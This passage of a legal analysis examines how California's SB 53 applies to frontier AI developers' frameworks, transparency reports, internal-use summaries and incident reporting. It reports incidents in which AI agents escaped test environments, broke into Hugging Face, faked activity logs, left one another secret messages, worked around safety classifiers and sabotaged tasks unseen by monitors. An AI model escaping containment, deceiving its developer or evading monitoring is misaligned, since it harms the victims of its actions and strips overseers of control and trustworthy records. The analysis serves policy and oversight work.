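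OpenAI's framework lets the Safety Advisory Group decide, in ambiguous cases, whether the framework covers a model. In this dispute, everyone agreed that the framework covered GPT-5.3-Codex but disagreed about what it required, so that power would not settle the matter. A court would also be unlikely to defer to the group, because a company could then avoid any violation by reinterpreting its own framework.

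A judge might borrow the contract-law rule that ambiguous text is read against whoever wrote it, which would favour the critics. But courts are also reluctant to penalise a defendant who could not reasonably have known what a rule meant, which would favour OpenAI. That argument is weaker when the defendant wrote the rule. The Act's instruction to construe it liberally doesn't resolve the matter, because it applies to the statute and not to a company's document.

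Internal records could matter more than either principle. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. The note in the system card would look like a late but honest clarification if records from 2025 show that staff already understood the safeguards to depend on autonomy, but like an excuse if that idea first appeared shortly before the release.

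The same problem arises with other companies' frameworks. According to Gallagher, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that it had run more. The increase looks material, but before the release only Google decided whether it was.

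### Changing the rule before a release

Under the 30-day rule for modifications, OpenAI could have rewritten the disputed passage on 4 February, released GPT-5.3-Codex the next day and published the change as late as 6 March. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the rule before the release.

However, the public release may be the wrong date for this rule, because the disputed safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment. The system card already listed GPT-5.3-Codex among the models OpenAI was monitoring internally. To avoid a breach, OpenAI would have had to amend the framework before internal use became large-scale.

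OpenAI described the note in its system card as an explanation of what the framework had meant all along, not an amendment, and promised to be more explicit in future versions. If a court decided that the note changed the rule, OpenAI would have had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. Even then, the change would probably not excuse an earlier breach.

### False and misleading statements

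The wider of the two bans covers statements by any frontier developer about "catastrophic risk from its frontier models or its management of catastrophic risk". The narrower one covers only statements by large frontier developers about how they implement or comply with their frameworks.

A lab with $40 million in revenue would violate the wider ban if it announced that its frontier model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent when its own tests showed that it can. The lab would not face the Act's civil penalty, which applies only to large developers. If it also falsely claimed to have followed a voluntary framework, the narrower ban would not apply, but the claim would probably still violate the wider one as a statement about how the lab manages catastrophic risk.

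Both bans also cover statements outside the documents that the Act requires, such as interviews, blog posts and testimony to legislators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model "that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). In the system card, however, OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached that level. The Act does not define "materially", but a court would probably ask whether the error could affect a reasonable person's judgement. The difference here is probably not material, since the post made the model sound more dangerous than OpenAI had established.

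The Act exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely calls a model safe without looking at the test results has acted in good faith but not reasonably. The exemption covers only statements, so it does not excuse a breach of the framework. A developer that breaks its own rule because it honestly misread it has still violated the Act, though the mistake might reduce the penalty because the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

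If a court adopted the critics' reading, OpenAI's belief in its own interpretation would not be a defence to the breach. But that belief might protect the spokesperson's claim of compliance, if the court found the interpretation both sincere and reasonable. The phrase "activating the associated safeguards" would also be inaccurate on the critics' reading. OpenAI could answer that the same system card discloses that it left out safeguards and why, so anyone who read all of it would not be misled.

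A false claim that a test took place is the easiest case. Suppose a large developer reports that outside biologists tested its model for help with pathogens, when they had tested only its predecessor. The claim is false, and it is material because it would lead readers to trust the new model more. If an employee had confused two files, the good-faith exception might apply, depending on whether the company had made a reasonable effort to check. If the developer's framework required the test, the developer would also have broken its framework, and good faith would not excuse that. OpenAI's card avoids this problem by stating that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a "near-final" version and that other testers attacked the cyber safeguards using earlier models.

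An optimistic forecast is harder to challenge. "We expect our safeguards to hold" is not false merely because the safeguards later fail, but it can be misleading if the speaker does not believe it or knows of strong evidence against it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI judged the risk from undiscovered universal jailbreaks (methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards) to be "sufficiently minimized", partly because finding one would be hard. The same card reports that paid or invited testers found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, and that the British government's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI's optimism is debatable, but readers had the evidence to judge it. The conclusion would have been much easier to call misleading if OpenAI had withheld those results. Even then, the ban might not cover statements about the risk from hackers who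 direct a model themselves, because the Act counts cyberattacks as catastrophic risks only when they lack meaningful human oversight.

Whether an **omission from a system card** is a violation depends on what the rest of the card says. The ban applies to statements, so complete silence about a subject probably does not violate it. But if a developer reports that its model passed three tests for loss of control and leaves out a fourth, in which the model switched off its monitoring, the card gives a false picture of the risk even though every sentence is true. A large developer that left out all four results would be publishing an incomplete transparency report, because it must summarise the results of the assessments it conducts under its framework. The good-faith exception does not cover that duty.

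The Attorney General's November suit, which relies on older laws, also accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about its efforts to test its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026).

### Do binding promises lead firms to promise less?

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the Act requires so little. He said a company need only adopt a plan of its choice and "communicate honestly about it". That freedom also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

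OpenAI's later framework fits that pattern. For cyber risk, its Tier 2 uses much of the wording of the old High level, but it requires only "appropriate" safeguards and has no separate entry on misalignment safeguards for internal deployment. A release like GPT-5.3-Codex would be much harder to challenge under the new framework. When OpenAI announced it, the company called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and did not mention that the new document lacks the disputed requirement. Gallagher makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. She describes its legally binding framework as "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached.

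xAI's history is more complicated because it apparently ignored its promise before the promise had legal force. Gallagher reports that in August 2025 the company set a limit of 50% on the MASK dishonesty test and a week later released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Under the Act, a release like that would have exposed xAI to a claim that it had broken its framework. By June 2026 the company had removed the limit.

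These cases fit the idea that legal force makes companies promise less, but they don't prove it. Anthropic weakened its voluntary policy too, and commercial pressure can explain much of that. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said its original form had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. His account suggests another danger of strict promises. A company may keep its promise but become too willing to conclude that a model falls below the threshold. OpenAI had to make this kind of judgement when it found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, though nothing public shows that pressure affected the finding.

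The ban on misleading statements limits how much a company can gain by moving its stronger promises into a voluntary policy. If Anthropic claimed that outside reviewers had examined a risk report when none had, that would be a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk, whichever document it appeared in. A sincere promise that the company later dropped would not have been false when made, but it could become misleading if the company decided not to keep it and left it on the website.

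## Reports before release and summaries of internal use

A framework describes how a developer handles risk in general. Outsiders depend on the transparency report for information about a particular model. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code requires every frontier developer to publish this report on its website "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Anthropic, in its post endorsing the bill, described the reports as coming "before deploying powerful new models", which is slightly stricter than the law, since a developer may publish the report and release the model at the same time.

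A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use. Large frontier developers must instead send Cal OES summaries of the risks of such use, and the public does not see these summaries.

### What the report contains

Every frontier developer must give seven items:

1. its website;
2. a way for a person to communicate with it;
3. the model's release date;
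4. the languages the model supports;
5. the modalities of its output, such as text or images;
6. its intended uses;
7. any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more:

1. the assessments of catastrophic risk that it conducted under its framework;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
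4. the other steps it took to fulfil its framework for this model.

None of the first seven items is about danger. A small lab could comply by giving its website and an email address and stating that the model was released on 1 March, answers in English and Spanish, produces text, is meant as a general assistant and may not be used to break the law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the late amendments were written to require only a "less stringent transparency report" from developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

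The four summaries are more informative, but their contents depend on the framework. The Act requires summaries of assessments conducted "pursuant to" the framework, so a developer may leave out tests that it ran only under a voluntary policy. Suppose two companies test their models for help with pathogens, for hacking and for loss of control. If one company's framework calls for all three tests and the other's calls only for the first, the second company can publish a much shorter report about the same work, though it would have to avoid misleading readers by what it left out.

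The Act doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. A developer could claim that "We tested the model for help with biological weapons and found the risk acceptable" is enough, because it mentions an assessment and a result. A court would probably expect the summary to include at least what kind of test the company ran and how the model did.

A developer can meet this requirement by including all of this information in a system card. OpenAI writes in its framework that the "Safety and Security Model Report" it prepares for each covered model is what California calls a transparency report, and that it also publishes details in system cards. The report can have any name but must be published, so if OpenAI kept a model report private, the system card would have to contain every required item.

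The section does not require a developer to correct a report after release, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, includes a change log. On 22 September the company revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. Those scores have little to do with catastrophic risk. But if a developer discovered that it had overstated how often a model refuses to help with nerve agents, and left the figure on its website, the Attorney General could argue that the developer was now making a misleading statement.

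### One system card against the list

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is useful to check because it names the Act. Fable and Mythos have identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos for people and organisations it has vetted.

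| Item in the Act | What the card provides | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Website and means of contact | Web address on the cover; link to a support page | Yes |
| Release date | 1 September 2026, as the date of the card | Probably |
| Languages | "Multilingual", with quality varying by language | Unclear |
| Output modalities | Text only | Yes |
| Intended uses | General use for Fable; vetted users' work in sensitive fields for Mythos | Probably |
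| Restrictions on use | Link to the Usage Policy; blocked tasks; vetting for Mythos | Probably |
| Risk assessments | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, alignment, hacking | Yes |
| Results | Findings for each area, some with stated uncertainty | Yes |
| Third-party involvement | Most tests in-house; outside evaluators, including METR | Yes |
| Other framework steps | Safeguards applied; outside testers' input to the launch decision | Yes |

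The entry on languages is the weakest. The Act requires "the languages supported by the frontier model", but Anthropic's introduction names none and says that Claude typically answers in the language of the user's input. A later chapter reports scores on two multilingual benchmarks, which may supply the missing information. A single release date also doesn't cover everything the card describes, because Anthropic planned to relax Mythos's cyber safeguards for vetted users later, "in the near future".

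The results are specific enough to be useful. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The findings of METR, which tests AI systems, were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model's ability to speed up AI research poses a low risk.

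All of this appears in the first 13 pages of a card more than 200 pages long. The rest includes detailed test results, coding benchmarks and an assessment of the model's welfare. The Act encourages developers to go beyond the minimum but does not require it, so a much shorter card could also comply. The table shows only that the card addresses each item, not that Anthropic's answers are correct.

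### When a model counts as deployed

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The definition doesn't require a public launch or a minimum number of users.

A preview for selected customers is therefore a deployment if they use the model for their own work. Mythos 5.1 is an example, because giving a vetted laboratory access for its research makes the model available to a third party for use. Calling the release a "beta" or "limited access" does not change when the report is due.

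A preview is harder to classify when the customers also report problems to the developer. If twenty companies run the developer's test tasks for two weeks and send back the failures, the main purpose is evaluation. If the same companies pay for access, put the model into their products and answer a monthly questionnaire, the main purpose is surely use. The difficult case is a free trial in which companies do their ordinary work and the developer studies the results. The Act does not specify whether the developer's purpose or the customer's matters. The exclusion describes the purpose of "making" the model available, which points to the developer's, but a court would probably also look at what the customers did with the model.

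Giving an outside evaluator access to a model does not count as deployment, however dangerous the model is. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a weakness in its isolated test environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low-severity and disclosed it in the card. If Anthropic had then decided not to release the model, it would not have had to publish a transparency report about the test. If an evaluator kept its access and used the model to write reports for paying clients, that access would no longer fit the exclusion for evaluation.

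An **open-weight release** is the clearest case of deployment. A developer could call it a research release and argue that its main purpose was to let academics evaluate the model, but that argument would fail if the licence let any company build products with the model. The timing rule matters most for open-weight releases because the developer can publish its risk assessment at the same time as the weights. If a biologist then finds an alarming result in the report, the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

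Use by the developer's own staff is not deployment, because employees are not third parties in the ordinary sense. A contractor who works on the developer's systems under its supervision probably isn't a third party either. It is less clear whether affiliates are. The Act combines affiliates' revenue to decide whether a developer is large, but does not treat affiliates as one person for any other purpose. If a lab gives an unreleased model to its parent's advertising division, the parent could well be a third party because it is a separate company.

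A developer can also offer a model through a product with a different name. Claude Security, a service that scans software for weaknesses, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers without the vetting required for direct access to the model. The better reading is that these customers use the model through the service, though arguably they use only the service. If they didn't count as using the model, a developer could avoid every transparency report by selling its models only inside branded products.

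### Updates and substantial modifications

Developers change their models often, but the Act requires a new report only for a "substantially modified" version. The Act does not define that term, but large frontier developers must explain in their frameworks how they apply it. Under any sensible test, the term would cover months of further reinforcement learning that made a model much better at hacking, but not a fix for misplaced commas.

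Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report on modified models but need not have a framework, so a court would have to interpret "substantially modified" directly in their case. Oddly, a small lab might then have to meet an objective standard while a large one could rely on its own standard.

OpenAI never uses the phrase in its framework. It does promise to update model reports, but only for models subject to the European Union's AI Act. The promise applies if OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting a model's risks. Its examples are a material change in capabilities through further training, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident.

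Even if OpenAI applied the same test in California, the test would not match state law. Under the framework, OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. In California, the need for a new report depends on the size of the modification. A model that had learned to write and run its own experiments would need one even if better safeguards had reduced its overall risk, and even if the developer planned to release a successor three weeks later. One could therefore reasonably argue that OpenAI's framework does not properly cover this part of the list of required subjects. OpenAI could answer that a test based on capabilities and risk does describe how it decides, and that its most capable models are on sale in Europe anyway.

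OpenAI's practice in September was better than its wording. On 22 September it added an appendix covering two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card. If these were frontier models, they needed a report whether they counted as new or modified. An appendix can serve as that report if it contains the required items for each model. Separate results are useful because related models can differ a great deal. On the Sandbox Bench test, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 software targets, while Sol and Luna succeeded against one each.

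A week later OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers and can send messages, use connected services and delegate work. Dots are a new product built on an existing model, Astra. The Act defines a frontier model by its training, which suggests that a model whose weights stay the same has not been modified. But the Act's definition of an AI model refers to a "machine-based system", and a court could read that to include the tools and instructions that determine what the model can do.

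The question matters because the surrounding software can change how a model behaves. OpenAI gave a dot a series of related tasks whose permissions changed along the way. It found moderate violations of the permitted scope in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten, but no severe ones. OpenAI published an appendix on these results on launch day, so nobody had to decide whether the law required it. Under the narrow reading, a less open company could have published nothing.

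Small changes can also add up. Suppose a developer updates a model every month, and each update raises its score on a hacking test by four percentage points. No single update looks substantial, but after eight months the score has risen by 32 points. A framework should therefore compare each version with the last one for which the developer published a report, although the Act doesn't specify which version to use for the comparison.

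### Summaries of internal use

The definition of "deploy" does not cover a model that a company never offers to anyone else, even if the company relies on it heavily. The Act therefore also requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its frontier models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page does not explain what a summary should contain.

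Cal OES has no express power to reject a schedule. Filing every six months would seem defensible if the developer's models and their internal uses change slowly, but filing every two years would not, because the developer might have replaced the model several times by then. Developers do not have to publish their schedules, and OpenAI's framework does not mention one, so outsiders cannot tell whether a filing is late.

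Even on the normal schedule, Cal OES can learn of a risk months after the company does. If a company assesses a model on 8 January, gives it to its engineers the next day and sends the summary on 31 March, the delay is 82 days. In that time, the model may have written much of the company's software.

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model's hacking skills and ability to act alone required safeguards even for internal deployment before release. The company restricted the model's use at first and required it to pass alignment tests before more staff could use it as a coding agent. It also monitored every use in which the model had access to tools, with a system that could page staff to stop the work. OpenAI paused some work until it met the new rules.

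The company also tested what Astra might do in that position. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, and in other tests, when told to attempt sabotage, it could sometimes carry it out without the internal monitors detecting it. These findings are directly relevant to whether a company can safely use the model internally. The public learned of them because OpenAI released Astra and published a card.

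Suppose instead that OpenAI's tests had shown a frontier model like Astra regularly exceeding its instructions, and that the company had cancelled the release but let its engineers keep using the model. OpenAI would owe no transparency report, because no third party could use the model. The Act would require only one regular disclosure about the model's risks, the summary to Cal OES. The public therefore gets the least information under the Act about a model that its developer considers too unreliable to release.

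It is debatable whether the tests that led to such a decision would belong in the summary. The Act doesn't define "internal use", and its definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately. OpenAI could argue that testing is part of development, and that it was assessing the risk of a public release. But a model's tendency to exceed its instructions is just as relevant when it works for OpenAI's engineers. If the company considered what that tendency could lead to inside its own network, its conclusion would be an assessment of internal-use risk, whatever had prompted the test. If "internal use" excluded testing, it would also exclude the activity that led to the attack on Hugging Face, since the models involved were being evaluated.

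Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI raises further concerns about what models do inside a company. The complaint alleges that agents compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. These are allegations, and losing control of an agent in a test does not necessarily create a catastrophic risk. The complaint also does not show whether OpenAI's summaries to Cal OES covered any of these events.

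Anthropic's card suggests that milder problems occur elsewhere too. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely starting other agents with those checks switched off. The model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, which made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. At just under that rate, 10 million outputs would include nearly 1,000 such cases.

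### If the developer makes no assessment

The duty to send summaries covers "any assessment", so a developer that has made none has nothing to summarise. Read alone, the provision would give developers an incentive not to make assessments.

The framework closes part of this gap, because it must cover internal use and the developer must comply with it. If a developer's framework requires an assessment before more than 100 employees get access to a new model, and the developer gives 2,000 employees access without one, it has violated the framework. It has probably not violated the separate duty to send a summary, because there is no assessment to summarize.

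How well this works depends on what the developer promises in its framework, and OpenAI's framework covers internal models only "in some cases". Suppose OpenAI's staff used an unreleased model to design experiments with dangerous viruses. If OpenAI decided that its framework did not cover that use and made no assessment, Cal OES would receive nothing about it. The Attorney General would have to show that the framework was too narrow to satisfy the Act.

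The duty becomes quite broad once somebody at the company examines the risk. The transparency report covers only assessments made under the framework, but the provision on internal use has no such limit. If a security engineer writes a six-page memo working out how a model could disable the company's monitoring and attack a power company, the memo should count even if no policy required it. A passing remark in a chat probably should not count.

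The duty also applies when an assessment finds no material risk. A developer might argue that such an assessment does not concern "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a material risk. But the section that tells Cal OES to set up the filing system refers to assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", so the Legislature evidently expected developers to submit negative findings too.

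The Act does not require a developer to report that it made no assessment. If Cal OES receives nothing from a company for six months, the company may have no internal use to assess, or it may have chosen a longer schedule, skipped the assessment or ignored the law. The agency could tell these cases apart if a rule required developers to submit a short filing every quarter that listed the frontier models in internal use and the date each was last assessed.

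## Reporting critical safety incidents

The summaries that large developers send to Cal OES cover potential risks. Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code requires every frontier developer to report incidents that have already happened, but only if they are "critical safety incidents". In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, but a senior Cal OES official concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

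### The four events

According to the statute's text on GovBuddy, a critical safety incident is any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes a copy, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

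A developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights unless the theft results in injury or death. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights in March and uses the model in September to disable a hospital's equipment, and a patient dies. The theft becomes a critical safety incident only after the patient's death. A single minor injury is enough to meet the threshold. Logging in with a stolen password probably does not count as access to the weights, because the intruder can only send the model questions.

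The Labor Code defines this event more broadly to determine which employees its whistleblower rules protect. Its definition covers any foundation model and includes thefts that cause only property damage. These rules can therefore protect an employee whose job is to prevent such thefts, even though the company would not have to report a theft that cost it $10 million and injured nobody.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk** will usually mean more than 50 victims or more than $1 billion in property damage, but smaller disasters are harder to classify. Suppose a model gives expert help in making a pathogen, someone releases the pathogen, and doctors contain the outbreak after four deaths. The developer could argue that no catastrophic risk materialised, because the Act defines one as a risk of more than 50 victims. The state could answer that the risk materialised when the pathogen was released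 and that only luck kept the death toll low. The developer's reading fits the definition slightly better, but courts must construe the Act liberally, which could favour the state.

The Act does not define **loss of control**. If a model that runs warehouse robots fails to stop when commanded and a robot breaks a worker's arm, the developer has to report the incident, but not if the robots only destroy $5 million of stock. It is less clear whether the developer has to report a chatbot that breaks its rules by persuading a user to hurt himself. The user is injured, but a model that the developer can still correct or switch off is not out of control in the ordinary sense.

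Deception of the developer is the only one of the four events that can happen without any harm. Some official and press summaries leave it out. For example, California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for an August hearing, describes the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

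An incident must meet several conditions to count as this event. A model that lies to a customer does not qualify, because the deception must be against the developer. A model that openly breaks through a barrier does not qualify either, because it deceives no one. The exception for evaluations applies if a model switches off its monitoring in a test designed to see whether it will. An incident would clearly qualify if a model that the developer's engineers use for ordinary work probed a power company's network and then, without any instruction, falsified the records its monitors read to hide the probing.

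None of the four events covers the misuse of a model well. Kyla Guru, who manages cyber threat policy at Anthropic, described such a case at the August hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). A Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's model to spy on 30 organisations in 2025, and the model did 80 to 90% of the work. Even if such an attack had killed someone, the Act would not clearly have required the developer to report it. Nobody stole the weights, the model was obeying its users, and the deception came from people. The remaining event, harm from a catastrophic risk, would require far more victims and, for a cyberattack, no meaningful human oversight.

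### Filing a report

The Act requires Cal OES to set up a reporting mechanism that includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The last item shows that the duty also covers models the developer has never released. The list does not include the model's name, the cause of the incident, or what the developer did to stop it.

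A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. It may amend the report if it learns more, but it does not have to, even if it finds the cause of an incident it had reported as unexplained. The Act encourages, but does not require, developers to report similar incidents involving foundation models below the compute threshold.

Members of the public can report incidents too. This could be useful when the victim of an attack knows about it before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July. Cal OES is required to review developers' reports but not the public's, and the section does not let it demand documents or question staff about either kind of report.

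Developers and the public file reports through the secure portal linked from the Cal OES page on the Act. On that page, Cal OES promises confidentiality and quotes the Act's rule on summaries of internal use, but it does not explain what a critical safety incident is, so anyone reporting one has to look up the definition in the bill.

If a developer learns that a critical safety incident puts anyone at imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority for that kind of incident. This can be a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, and need not be Cal OES. For example, a developer that found its model secretly operating inside a water company's control system might call the FBI and the local emergency services. It should still send Cal OES the ordinary report. The 15-day rule is "subject to" the emergency rule, so a developer could argue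 that the emergency call replaces the report, but the Act does not clearly provide for that.

The 24-hour rule has a gap because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and most of those require that someone has already been harmed. If a gang steals a model's weights and announces that it will use them to poison a reservoir tomorrow, the developer knows of an imminent danger. But the theft is not a critical safety incident because it has not yet resulted in death or injury. This section therefore does not require the developer to call the police, though any sensible company would.

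### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and it ran the models in a test environment without internet access. The models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

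Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents were active inside the company's systems for about two and a half days. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to such tests. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

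METR published an independent report with more details in late August. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and some 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents had also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local.

Assuming at least one of the models was above the compute threshold, the first three events are easy to rule out. No one has reported a death or an injury, and the known losses are far below $1 billion. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the Act requires a developer to report that only if it causes physical harm.

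The dispute is over whether the agents deceived OpenAI. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the conditions in July and found each one uncertain. They could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to finish the task, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August findings that the agents faked activity logs largely fill that gap. Faking logs is deceptive in the ordinary sense, and the developer is their obvious reader. OpenAI could still argue that the agents faked them to do well in the test and not to subvert its monitoring.

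OpenAI could also point out that all this happened during an evaluation. The law's exception for evaluations applies only to deception, and only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that gets around the developer's controls. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exception when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena also think the incident arguably falls outside the exception.

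The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Act does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that an attack with limited financial loss and no injuries falls far short of a catastrophe.

On the other hand, this condition concerns risk and does not require actual harm. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. If OpenAI had assumed that its test environment would contain the agents and that its logs were reliable, the attack showed that both assumptions were wrong and that the risk was higher than the company had thought. OpenAI later called the attack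 a "warning shot". The Legislature's findings also support a broad reading because they describe incident reports as a way to respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public.

On the facts known in July, OpenAI had a good argument that it did not have to report the attack. The evidence of concealment weakened that argument considerably. The question now depends mainly on whether the last condition was met, and a court could reasonably decide that either way.

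Cal OES agreed with OpenAI. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the agency's Homeland Security Division, told the 10 August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR had not yet published its findings on the faked logs. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside the law. The agency's opinion would not bind a court, and the Attorney General, who enforces the reporting duty, has sued OpenAI over the attack under other laws.

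### Anthropic's incidents and other escapes

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. Guru told the hearing that someone had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake, and that the models acted as though they were still inside the exercise. The models used very basic techniques, and no customer data was affected. Anthropic halted the testing, told the organisations and asked an outside group to review the incidents.

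If Guru's account is right, none of the three cases was a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the models did not have to deceive Anthropic or get around its controls to reach the internet. The connection was already open. The exception for evaluations is therefore irrelevant, and so is the question of how much the incident increased the risk.

| Event | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Any one of Anthropic's three incidents |
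|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with weights, with injury | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No; known losses far too small | No |
| Loss of control, with injury | Control lost, but no known injury | Arguably lost, but no known injury |
| Deception of the developer | Disputed, mainly over increased catastrophic risk | Probably not; no sign of deception |

Two other cases help show what the exception for evaluations covers. In the first, a test from April, a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from an isolated system and send a message. According to KQED, the model did so and then built a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not requested. The test was designed to elicit the escape but not these additional steps. Even so, the additional steps would probably not qualify as deception, because there is no indication that the model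 hid them from Anthropic.

In the second case, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Attorney General's complaint. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. The exception for evaluations would not apply, because this was a training run. Even so, OpenAI would have to report the incident only if the agent had used deception that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The laws of New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena, so these cases would be just as uncertain there.

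### When a developer discovers an incident

The 15 days begin when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", but the Act does not define discovery. Suppose the attack on Hugging Face was reportable. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had traced the attack to its own models, so if that tracing counts as discovery, the report was due by 5 August at the latest. But the best argument for a duty to report depends on the faked logs, so OpenAI could say that it discovered a critical safety incident only when its staff learned of them. If they learned of them as late as 26 August, when OpenAI published its own longer account, the report was due by 10 September. They probably learned of them earlier, since Fortune (2026) reported that at a security conference at the beginning of August, OpenAI staff were already describing how the agents had collaborated through message boards.

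OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May. That activity came before the July attack, so it matters only if it was itself a critical safety incident, and too little is public to tell. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

A broader question is whether a developer can "discover" an incident that it should have noticed but did not. The ordinary meaning of "discovering" suggests actual knowledge. Under that reading, a company that rarely checks its logs will have fewer deadlines to meet than a careful one. Anthropic found its three cases only because it went back and looked. When California courts decide how long someone has to sue, they often count from when the person had reason to suspect the facts, and the Attorney General could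 ask for the same approach here. Under that approach, a developer could not delay a report by leaving its alerts unread. The Attorney General's suit alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had been escaping before July, according to CBS News.

### No publicly known reports

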